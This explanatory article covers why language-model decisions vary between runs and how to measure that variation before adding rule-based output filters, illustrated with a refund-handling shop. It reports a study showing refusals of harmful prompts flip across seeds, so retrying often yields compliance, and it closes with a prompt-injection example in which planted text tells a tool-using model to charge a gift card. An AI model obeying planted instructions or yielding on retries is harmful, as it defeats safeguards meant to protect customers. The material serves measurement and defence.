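# Rule-based filtering of language-model outputs to make decisions more consistent

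## Why the same request gets different decisions

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece partly by chance. Organisations also use these models to make decisions, such as whether an insurance claim is valid, whether a post breaks a site's rules, or whether a customer gets a refund. Because of the element of chance, a model can reach different decisions when it receives the same request twice. A common remedy is rule-based filtering, in which fixed code accepts or rejects each output without calling a model again, and only accepted outputs take effect. How much filtering helps depends on what causes the decisions to differ.

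Suppose an online shop uses a model to handle refund requests. The model reads the customer's message, the order record and the refund policy, writes a few hundred words of reasoning, and ends with a short record that gives a decision (approve or deny), an amount and a reason. The shop acts on the decision, and the wording around it can vary without consequence. Occasionally a response is unusable because it breaks off halfway or ends in "partially approve", which the shop's software cannot process. If the shop sends one borderline request ten times, it might get six denials, three approvals and one unusable response. Each of the ten is a candidate output, which is the model's whole response before any rule is applied to it.

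A rule-based filter for this shop might check that the decision is one of the two permitted words, that the order number exists and that the amount does not exceed the price paid. The unusable response fails these checks, so the shop samples another or turns to its fallback, such as a human reviewer. The other nine responses pass, but three are approvals and six are denials. The filter does not resolve this disagreement unless one of its rules bears on the decision itself.

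In some systems, decisions vary only because some runs fail. *ARIA* (2026) describes a framework for testing car infotainment systems with a language model, and reports six test scenarios run five times each. Within each scenario, all the runs that reached a verdict (working or faulty) agreed, and the variation came from runs that ended in an error. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps gave the same result every time, while those with more than seven were less stable. Thirty runs is a small sample, but a filter that discards errors would suit a system like this.

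In other cases, a model gives valid answers that differ between runs. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about healthcare decisions to 19 model configurations, ten times for each condition, and the most common answer accounted for a median of 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question. The paper calls this quite uniform, which is fair for five- and seven-point scales, where neighboring answers differ only mildly, but a change from approve to deny reverses the decision. In a spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the language model Luna graded 82 cases twice, and the two gradings agreed on 71.

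### From token probabilities to text

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of token *v* is exp(*z*ᵥ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens, where *z* is a token's score. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at random at a line of length 1, divided into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The token whose piece the dart hits is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats.

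Temperature is a setting that adjusts the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the software picks one at random. The software divides every token's score by the temperature *T*, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Temperatures below 1 shift probability from less likely tokens to more likely ones, and as *T* approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Temperature 0 is meant to make the software always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

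At any temperature above 0, every token has some chance of being chosen. According to Aboulalaâ, if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a response of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on it. Operators therefore usually also cut off the tail, keeping only the most probable tokens before the draw. This removes oddities, but the draw can still pick either of two plausible tokens that have similar probabilities and lead to different decisions.

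### How one early token redirects the rest

Most differences between tokens don't change the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain between "company" and "company's", when either leads to the same result. To find the tokens that do matter, one has to swap them and let the model continue from there.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-3.5's responses to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They went through one response to each question token by token. At each position, they tried the alternative tokens that had a probability of at least 5%, had the model write 30 endings from each, and recorded the final answers. They call a token a forking token if the mix of final answers changes abruptly at its position.

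The correct answer to one question was Robin Tunney, an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token, hers was the most frequent answer among the endings. At that token the response named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and almost every ending from there gave her as the answer. In a physics question, the fork was a digit. The model's equation came to 8.9, the right answer, but the next line began with "9", which had a probability of 54% against 29% for "8", and the response went on to give 9.8. Some forks looked trivial. In one word problem, an opening bracket before an inessential remark changed the most frequent answer from one sum of money to another.

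Bigelow and colleagues' statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 27% to 43% of the questions in the mathematics and question-answering tasks, in 63% of those that asked the model to join the last letters of names, and in none of the simple coin-flip puzzles. In the actress question, the probability of the final answer was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last, so a filter rule that tested the model's confidence in its closing words would not have flagged the answer.

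GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current ones often reason at far greater length before they answer, but the same pattern appears in them. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that in some reasoning models, starting with the token "Okay" rather than "Let" or "To" can change the structure, length and accuracy of what follows. On competition mathematics, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that the forking points its method picked out were mostly small symbols and digits, yet 83% of them fell within a key reasoning step or right after one. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that models whose first step was wrong usually ended with a wrong answer, more so on difficult problems.

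The part of the reasoning where the answer can still change may be short. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the answer that reasoning models would give if stopped after each step. The models typically moved from a series of temporary guesses to a stable answer, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change the answer's probability, and the researchers could cut the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

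In some cases, a model settles on a decision before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations and could predict whether the model would call an external tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Two identical requests produce the same activations at that point, apart from tiny numerical differences, so a decision already settled by then should come out the same each time. The refund requests that get different decisions are more likely to be those where the decision is not yet settled.

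### Why greedy decoding can approve what sampling mostly denies

Greedy decoding removes the randomness in token choice that can lead to different decisions, so in principle the same request produces the same output every time. This does not ensure that the decision is the right one.

Suppose the model's reasoning on the borderline refund can open in two ways. With probability 0.55 it starts from the customer's complaint (call this A), and with probability 0.45 from the expiry of the return window (B). After A, it approves 60% of the time. After B, it never approves. Under sampling, the probabilities are:

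- approve: 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33
- deny: 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.67

Sampling therefore produces a denial two times in three. Greedy decoding selects A because its probability is 0.55, against 0.45 for the alternative. For simplicity, suppose one more token decides the outcome after A, with probability 0.60 for approve and 0.40 for deny. Greedy decoding then selects approve, so it approves this refund every time, even though denial is twice as probable overall.

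This happens because greedy decoding compares tokens one step at a time, while the probability of a decision is the sum over all the paths that end in it. In the refund case, two paths end in denial. The more probable one, through B, has a probability of 0.45, compared with 0.33 for the greedy path, but it starts with the less probable first token. Aboulalaâ makes a related point about whole texts, that taking the most probable token at each step need not yield the most probable sequence. *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model* (2016) had already warned that an early choice with a high probability can turn out badly when everything after it is improbable.

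This also happens in real outputs. The response about the actress came from greedy decoding, which wrote "Mia Sara" at a point where Robin Tunney was still the most frequent answer among sampled endings. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) found something similar in Google's PaLM 2. When the model was asked whether a year was odd or even, greedy decoding went straight to an answer that was little better than a guess. Other first tokens led to answers with worked reasoning.

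Intermediate temperatures have a stranger effect. The table applies the temperature formula to both choices in the refund example.

| Temperature | Runs that open with A | Approvals among those runs | Approvals overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 88% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% | 87% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 to make the system more consistent changes the split in its decisions from 33/67 to 65/35. Each token becomes more predictable, but the decisions are about as inconsistent as before, and the majority has switched sides.

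Greedy decoding also magnifies small differences between requests. Suppose another customer phrases the same complaint slightly differently and the probability of A drops from 0.55 to 0.49. The approval rate then falls from 33% to 29% with sampling, but from 100% to 0% with greedy decoding. Repeated runs of either request would look perfectly consistent under greedy decoding, so variation between similar requests must be measured separately.

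### Why temperature 0 still varies on shared servers

Even at temperature 0, a language model does not always give the same output for the same prompt. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times to two small models and divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. At a temperature of 0.7, this ratio was 0.99 for both models, so almost every run produced a new text. At temperature 0, it fell to 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini, which ran on OpenAI's servers, and to 0.09 for llama3.1-8b, which ran locally. A perfectly repeatable model would score between 0.03 and 0.05, because its single repeated text still counts as one distinct text, so the local model came close. The ratio measures differences in wording, and texts with different wording may well carry the same decision.

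The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the calculations that produce a model's text usually add in a fixed order, and that the same computation on the same data gives the same result to the last bit. It concludes that the variation is mostly not due to the commonly cited cause, which is that a graphics processor's many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order and so produce different sums from run to run.

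A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch because that is faster, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The kernels (the small programs that carry out each mathematical operation on the processor) split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. A refund request that arrives at a quiet moment can therefore get slightly different scores from an identical one that arrives at a busy moment, even though no part of the system behaves randomly.

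To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, for 1,000 tokens each. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When Thinking Machines used batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, which establishes that the original kernels caused the variation. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, so the count of 80 is little evidence of how many decisions would have changed.

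The fix makes responses slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some tuning. Only whoever runs the servers can apply the fix, so the shop that rents a model through a provider's interface can't use it, because it doesn't control batching.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such small errors change token probabilities. They ran each test question 50 times alongside varying batches of other questions, on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of processor. Most probabilities hardly changed. The variation was substantial only for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, and it grew with batch size.

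The softmax function explains this. The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the same variation changes the probabilities more when the tokens' scores are close. With two tokens, a small change *δ* in the gap between their scores changes the probability *p* of the first by roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. The multiplier is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, 0.16 at 0.2 or 0.8, and about 0.01 at 0.99. Fu and colleagues tested only fairly small models, each on a single processor, but the formula holds for any model that uses softmax.

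At temperature 0, the range of token probabilities where the text is at risk of changing is narrower than 0.2 to 0.8, because the text changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. In the refund example, A would have to lose more than five percentage points to fall behind B. Only about 1% of the token probabilities in Fu and colleagues' data varied by that much across 50 runs. If the two openings had probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, half a point would be enough. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a language-proficiency benchmark, describe temperature 0 as near-deterministic because the output can still vary where the top tokens are almost equally probable, and one reversal can change the rest of the response.

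Systems that give a verdict without reasoning at length first have fewer points at which the decision can reverse. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent the same 50 comparisons twice to five hosted "decision models", services that return a choice together with its probability. Four models repeated all their choices and the fifth repeated 96% of them, although the probabilities shifted slightly between calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran one such model, Jev, five times, and about 3% of its verdicts on one set of graded answers changed at least once. Verdicts changed only in cases where the average probability was within 0.1 of an even split.

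### Telling sampling, numerical noise and provider changes apart

A model may approve a refund request on Monday and deny the same request on Tuesday for three reasons. Sampling may have drawn a different token. Numerical noise may have changed which token ranked first when two were almost equally likely. Or the provider may have changed the model, the software around it, or the way it handles a setting.

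Sampling is usually the largest of the three, and temperature controls it, but only if the setting reaches the sampler. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support the temperature parameter. The gateway that carried the requests accepted the setting anyway and silently dropped it. Burkert and colleagues encountered reasoning models that must use their default temperature whenever reasoning is on. These restrictions make some published results hard to interpret. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) varied the temperature of GPT 5.4 from 0 to 1 on a task of judging software requirements. Median accuracy stayed between 0.64 and 0.66, and results still varied between runs at the low settings. Temperature may matter little for that task, or the setting may never have reached the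 sampler.

Numerical noise occurs even when no one changes anything, and it varies with server load. When the temperature is above 0, the randomness of sampling tends to hide it. If noise moves the probability of A from 0.55 to 0.53, approvals fall from 33% to just under 32%, a difference that would take thousands of runs to detect.

Unlike both of these causes, changes by the provider persist, shifting the probabilities for every later request, sometimes without notice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used "jev-latest", a name that points to whichever version is current, in its main runs and did not record which version answered. A separate stability study on the same day did record the version, and all 2,250 requests went to 1.13.0. *To Jev or Not to Jev*, published two months later, reports results for version 1.14. Fu and colleagues also point to work on detecting providers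 that quietly substitute a cheaper or less precise version of a model, which auditors can attempt by comparing outputs over repeated queries. A shop can guard against changes that aren't deceptive by requesting a fixed version where the provider offers one, and by logging the version and settings with every decision.

The filter has none of this information. It receives a finished text that ends in "approve" or "deny", and the text looks the same whatever produced it. Suppose a provider's update raises the approval rate after opening A from 60% to 80%. The shop then approves 44% of such requests instead of 33%, and those outputs all pass the same rules as before.

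## Measuring how much decisions vary before any filter is added

To find out how often a model reaches different decisions on the same request, the shop has to send each request repeatedly and count the decisions. A filter cannot measure this because it processes one response at a time. The counts for one request estimate its raw distribution, which is how often each decision occurs before any rule applies. Without this baseline, the shop cannot tell later whether a filter made its decisions more consistent.

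### The repeated-run protocol

The shop starts with a sample of real requests that includes borderline ones in the same proportion as customers send them. It fixes the model version, the full prompt, the temperature and any length limit where it can, and records any setting it can't control, such as GPT-5's temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task three times on GPT-5 to see how much the results varied.

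The shop then runs each request *n* times, starting afresh each time. Caching and timing can make the decisions look more consistent than they are. A cache stores a response and returns it when the same request arrives again. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* bypassed the cache when Luna graded the same cases a second time. Ten repeats sent within a few seconds run under similar server load, so they miss some of the numerical noise that customers encounter over a week. It is better to run the whole set of requests before repeating any, and to spread these passes over busy and quiet hours.

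Next, the shop extracts the decision from each response and ignores the wording. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times at temperature 0 on eight multiple-choice tasks. On a task about humorous edits of band and film names, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but the same text for none of them. On college mathematics, it again gave the same text in all ten runs for none of the questions, and the same answer for only 50%. Comparing the texts would have scored both tasks at zero, even though the decisions were much more stable on the first. The models are old, but the problem with comparing wording doesn't depend on the model.

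Unusable responses should count as a separate outcome, because dropping them at this stage hides the variation that a filter is most likely to remove. Where possible, fixed code should extract the decision from each response, because a second model that labels the responses can be inconsistent too.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose ten runs of the borderline refund request produce seven denials and three approvals. The simplest measure is the share of runs that match the most common decision, here 0.7. *LUMOS* (2026) uses this measure and points out that it doesn't depend on correctness, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 1. The paper's figures combine one greedy response with ten sampled at temperature 1, so they don't describe either setting alone.

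Pairwise agreement is the chance that two independent runs on the same request reach the same decision. If the true probabilities of denial and approval are 0.7 and 0.3, two runs both deny with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both approve with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Pairwise agreement is therefore 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so a customer who sends the same request twice has a 58% chance of getting the same answer both times.

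Ten runs give only estimates of the probabilities of denial and approval, and the sum of their squares comes out slightly too high because it includes each run's match with itself. Counting only pairs of different runs avoids this. Ten runs with seven denials and three approvals form 45 pairs, of which 21 are two denials and 3 are two approvals, so the estimate is 24/45, or 0.53, instead of 0.58. The difference shrinks as the number of runs grows.

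A stricter measure is the share of inputs on which all runs agree. The borderline request fails this measure, and would fail even if only one of the ten runs had approved it. The measure falls as the number of runs rises, even when the system stays the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of a system that returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only about 43% of the time. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the figures are 37% for three runs and less than 3% for ten. Two results are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

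Entropy measures how evenly the runs spread over the possible decisions. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all decisions, where *p* is each decision's share of the runs. For the seven-to-three split, this is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or 0.88 bits. Entropy is 0 when all runs agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two decisions. It is most useful when there are several possible decisions, because the share of the most common one does not depend on how the remaining runs divide.

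| Split of ten runs | Most common decision | Pairwise agreement (squared shares) | Pairwise agreement (counted pairs) | All runs agree | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | no | 0.47 |
| 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53 | no | 0.88 |
| 5–5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | no | 1.00 |

Choosing at random between two decisions would give a pairwise agreement of 0.50, so 0.58 is a poor result. The baseline is lower when there are more options. In the healthcare questions of *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, a model choosing at random would pick any given answer 20% of the time on the five-point scale and 14% on the seven-point scale.

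Some researchers correct for chance with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same answers were shuffled among all inputs. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) ran each prompt five times, and every model's answers agreed on at least 97% of the prompts about nuclear proliferation, yet DeepSeek's alpha was slightly negative. For example, if 100 prompts are run five times each and every answer is the same except for one on each of three prompts, the observed disagreement is 0.0120, the expected disagreement is 0.01195, and alpha is −0.004. A shop that denies almost every request could get the same misleading result, so it should also report the uncorrected agreement.

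None of these measures accounts for how much a disagreement matters. The nuclear benchmark therefore also counts the escalation prompts on which a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The shop could similarly count switches between approval and denial separately from small changes in the amount.

### How many runs are enough

If ten runs all produce a denial, the model may still approve the request fairly often. If the true approval rate is *r*, the chance of ten denials in a row is (1 − *r*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 26%. Ten denials are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that approves the request one time in four. For *n* identical decisions, the upper bound on the rate of the opposite decision is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* once *n* is above about 30.

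| Runs, all with the same decision | Highest compatible rate of other decisions (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Three runs that give the same decision are too few to establish which decision is more common. Ten runs with seven denials are also too few, because the 95% interval for the denial rate is 35% to 93%. With 70 denials in 100 runs, the interval narrows to 60% to 79%.

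Detecting a change takes even more runs. If a provider's update raises the approval rate on one request from 33% to 44%, the shop needs about 300 runs before the update and 300 after it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

If the shop only wants to know the average agreement across all its requests, two runs of each request are enough, provided there are many requests. For example, Luna's 71 matches in 82 repeated gradings give an estimated average pairwise agreement of 87%, with a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. With 1,000 cases, the same design would have a margin of about 2 points. Two runs can't identify the unstable requests, though, because an unstable request will often give the same decision twice. A practical plan is to run every request twice and then run a smaller set, including the borderline ones, 100 times or more.

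### Variation within one request and between requests

Two shops that each approve half of all requests can differ in how consistently they decide. One tosses a coin for every request, so a customer who makes the same request twice may get different answers. This can't happen at the other shop, which always approves the same half of requests and denies the rest.

The law of total variance separates variation within requests from variation between them. If an approval counts as 1 and a denial as 0, and *pᵢ* is the chance of approval for request *i*, then the variance within that request is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), and the variance between requests is the variance of the *pᵢ*. The total variance is the average within-request variance plus the between-request variance. Both shops have a total variance of 1/4, which is all within requests in the first shop and all between requests in the second. For decisions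 with two outcomes, pairwise agreement on a request is 1 − 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), so average agreement measures the within-request part.

Miller (2024) applies this split to temperature in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the variance within questions but raises the variance between them to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

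Miller's second example shows that lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances of a correct answer range evenly from 1/3 to 1 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0 raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4 and increases the variance between questions about fivefold. He therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature.

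His concern is the precision of test scores, but a shop has different aims. Moving the variation out of individual requests helps a customer who asks twice but, as in the greedy-decoding example, harms customers with similar cases who get opposite decisions. The shop should therefore report the overall approval rate and the variance between requests alongside the agreement between repeats. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, adds that of the common ways to reduce this noise, only averaging over runs and fixing the random seed leave the mean unchanged. Lower temperatures and majority votes change it.

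The split also determines how much information repeats provide. Ten runs of each of 100 requests produce 1,000 decisions, but these are not independent. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of observations by 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of runs per request and *ρ* is the share of the total variance that lies between requests. In Miller's first example, *ρ* is 1/3 at temperature 1, so the divisor is 4, and the 1,000 decisions provide as much information about the overall approval rate as 250 independent ones. At temperature 0, *ρ* is 1, and they provide only as much as 100. Adding new requests therefore improves the estimate of that rate more than adding the same number of repeats.

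A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same between runs while its individual answers change. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the accuracy of the decision model Jev stayed between 87.98% and 88.30% over three runs, but its answers changed at least once on 24 of 1,273 questions. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), by Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, found a much larger effect. It repeated general-knowledge questions ten times and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. At temperature 1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an average accuracy of 61.6%, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.3 points, but it was consistent on just 50% of the questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was consistent on 94% at the same temperature and on 98% at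 temperature 0.3, where it gave consistently wrong answers to 18% of all questions.

These changes cancel out in the average because some answers become wrong while others become right. The shop's weekly approval rate could likewise stay flat while individual customers get different decisions.

Filtered decisions will later be compared with the baseline, and the comparison is far more precise if both use the same requests. Wang gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions and two models that each solve about half of them. If the models answer different questions, once each, their scores must differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance. If they answer the same questions and the results are averaged over many runs, 2 to 4 points is enough. A rule-based filter allows an even closer comparison because it can run on stored text. The shop can save every raw response from the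 baseline and later test any set of rules on those same responses, so no difference between the two sides comes from generating new ones.

### How often refusals change between seeds

Safety tests often send a harmful prompt once and record whether the model refuses. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how reliable that single result is by sending 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws, so a new seed means a new sample. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt counted as flipping if its five labels at one temperature were not all the same.

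| Model | Prompts that flip at temperature 0 | Prompts that flip at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Seeds should make no difference at temperature 0, so those flips have other causes. Some came from variation in the models' responses. Qwen 2.5, for example, gave five identical responses for only 17.6% of the prompts. Other flips came from the judge, Claude, which gave different labels to identical responses on 9 of those 154 prompts. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore due to the judge. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would cause about 51 flips. That is an extrapolation, and for Llama the judge labelled identical responses differently on only 1 prompt of 643. Claude ran at its default temperature of 1, which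 probably contributed to its inconsistency. Extracting "approve" or "deny" with fixed code avoids this source of error.

The flip rate also depends on how the decision is defined. Over all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average. The figure fell to 11.4% when Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, and to 17.8% when he merged it with full compliance. The choice of measure also affects how large the variation appears. Between temperatures 0 and 1, the average share of runs with the most common label fell only from 0.977 to 0.942, while the average flip rate rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. Both measures describe the same data, in which most prompts are stable and a minority vary a lot.

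Most of that minority were borderline requests. For Llama, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text had fewer than 16 of their 20 labels in agreement, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Keyword matching assigned these categories afterwards, so they are rough, but the results fit the expectation that decisions vary most where the right answer is unclear. A shop that measures average consistency across all its refund requests will therefore learn little about the borderline ones.

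Larsen also estimated how many runs a tester needs. For Llama at temperature 1, one run matched the majority label of the five seeds 90.3% of the time, and three runs matched it 94.8% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, since the runs being tested were among the five that set the majority. A few runs are often enough to find the usual decision, but showing that the other decision is rare, as the bounds above do, takes many more.

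Decisions that a model makes only rarely matter when people can try again. Among the 454 prompt-model pairs with at least one compliant response, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two. If a shop allowed resubmission, a customer whose refund has a 33% chance of approval each time would succeed within five attempts 87% of the time.

### What thirty runs add to a benchmark score

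*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated entire benchmark tests 30 times to compare 12 models and, on the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, ten reasoning strategies, which range from answering directly to searching through many partial solutions. The six tasks included mathematics, programming and questions that need facts from several documents. On the multi-document questions, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs, so someone who ran each once would have ranked them wrongly or seen a tie nearly a quarter of the time. On the same questions, the best model beat the second-best in 88% of head-to-head runs.

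The choice of 30 runs was based on a statistical power calculation, which found that at least nine were needed to detect troublesome variation. The typical 95% interval for a strategy's score was about 5 percentage points wide after three runs, 2.3 after ten and 1.7 after thirty, so most of the gain in precision came from the first ten runs. These figures apply to average scores over dozens of questions. For a single decision, the 10% bound after 30 identical runs still holds.

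Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 didn't consistently narrow the spread of scores, unlike in Larsen's results. Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that token sampling doesn't fully explain the spread, and suggest server batching and randomness within the strategies as other possible causes. This is plausible in their setup, since many of the strategies call a hosted model repeatedly for each question, and runs can diverge at each call. Larsen collected one response per run from models on his own hardware.

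Two of their other interventions are relevant to filters. Better prompts and more tolerant parsing, which dealt only with the form of answers, raised average scores but barely changed the width of the intervals. In an arithmetic puzzle, the researchers also replaced the model's own assessment of partial solutions with an exact check of whether each could still succeed. This raised scores and reduced the variation between runs.

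The scores are averages, so they don't show how often individual answers changed. The closest evidence is the researchers' breakdown of the variance in results on single questions. Consistent differences between tasks, systems and questions explained most of it, shifts that affected a whole run explained about 1%, and roughly a quarter was unexplained. The breakdown doesn't separate out changes in individual answers from run to run, so these should fall mainly into the unexplained quarter.

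### Vulnerability reports that differ between runs

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of decision that people act on. They gave six models the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one publicly known security flaw, and used five different prompts. They ran each of the resulting 20 cases per model three times, and two of the researchers checked whether each of the 360 reports contained the known flaw.

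| Model | Flaws found in each run | Same result in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50%, 50%, 45% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 45%, 50%, 45% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55%, 70%, 65% | 75% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50%, 35%, 60% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35%, 35%, 35% | 50% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35%, 30%, 45% | 50% |

Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in 7 of 20 cases in every run, but the 7 cases differed from run to run. In half of the 20 cases, it found the flaw in some runs and missed it in others.

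The samples are small, and three runs per case will have missed some of the variation. Usage limits also meant the experiment took several weeks, so changes by the providers may have added to the differences. The consistency figures may still be too favorable, because all 90 attempts to find the flaw in one plugin failed, and its five cases therefore count as consistent for every model. In the other 15 cases, each Qwen model gave the same result in all three runs only 5 times (33%), while three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time.

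The researchers confirmed that the flaw was exploitable. In the reasoning logs they examined, models that reached the relevant code concluded that it was safe because the plugin had already cleaned the user's input, but they overlooked a later step that undid the protection. All six models were perfectly consistent from run to run on that plugin, and every report missed the flaw.

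## Choosing the rules and what happens to a rejected output

Once the shop knows how much its decisions vary, it has to choose its filter's rules and decide what to do with a response that fails them. Most rules can only check whether a decision is permissible, and for a borderline refund, both approval and denial may be permissible.

### What a rule can test

The simplest rules check an output's format, such as whether the record is complete and each field holds the right type of data. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, applied such rules to 3,997 responses from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Of these, 1,126 failed, including 878 from one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In 681 of the failures, the checking software could not read the record because the model had put it inside a markdown fence (the marks that set off code in a chat window).

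Other rules restrict values to a list of permitted words, a range of numbers, a maximum length or a pattern of characters. These rules can reject sensible answers. Verma's rules required identifiers to begin with a letter, so a GPT-5.6 model failed when it wrote "888_7th_avenue" for an entity whose name was a street address.

A filter can also compare parts of the same response. For example, a refund record that gives a reason for denial should not contain the decision "approve". Verma included four such checks, including whether the stated number of facts matched the number listed. No response failed them, but the filter applied them only to responses that had already passed the other rules. These checks compare the model's claims only with each other, so a response that is consistently wrong about the order can still pass.

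A comparison with a trusted record can catch such a misreading. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a filter for models that act through software tools, for instance by changing an order. The filter takes its facts from the organisation's database, not from the model's claims. In one example, an attacker plants text instructing the model to charge the price difference on an exchange to a gift card. The filter blocks the charge because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange.

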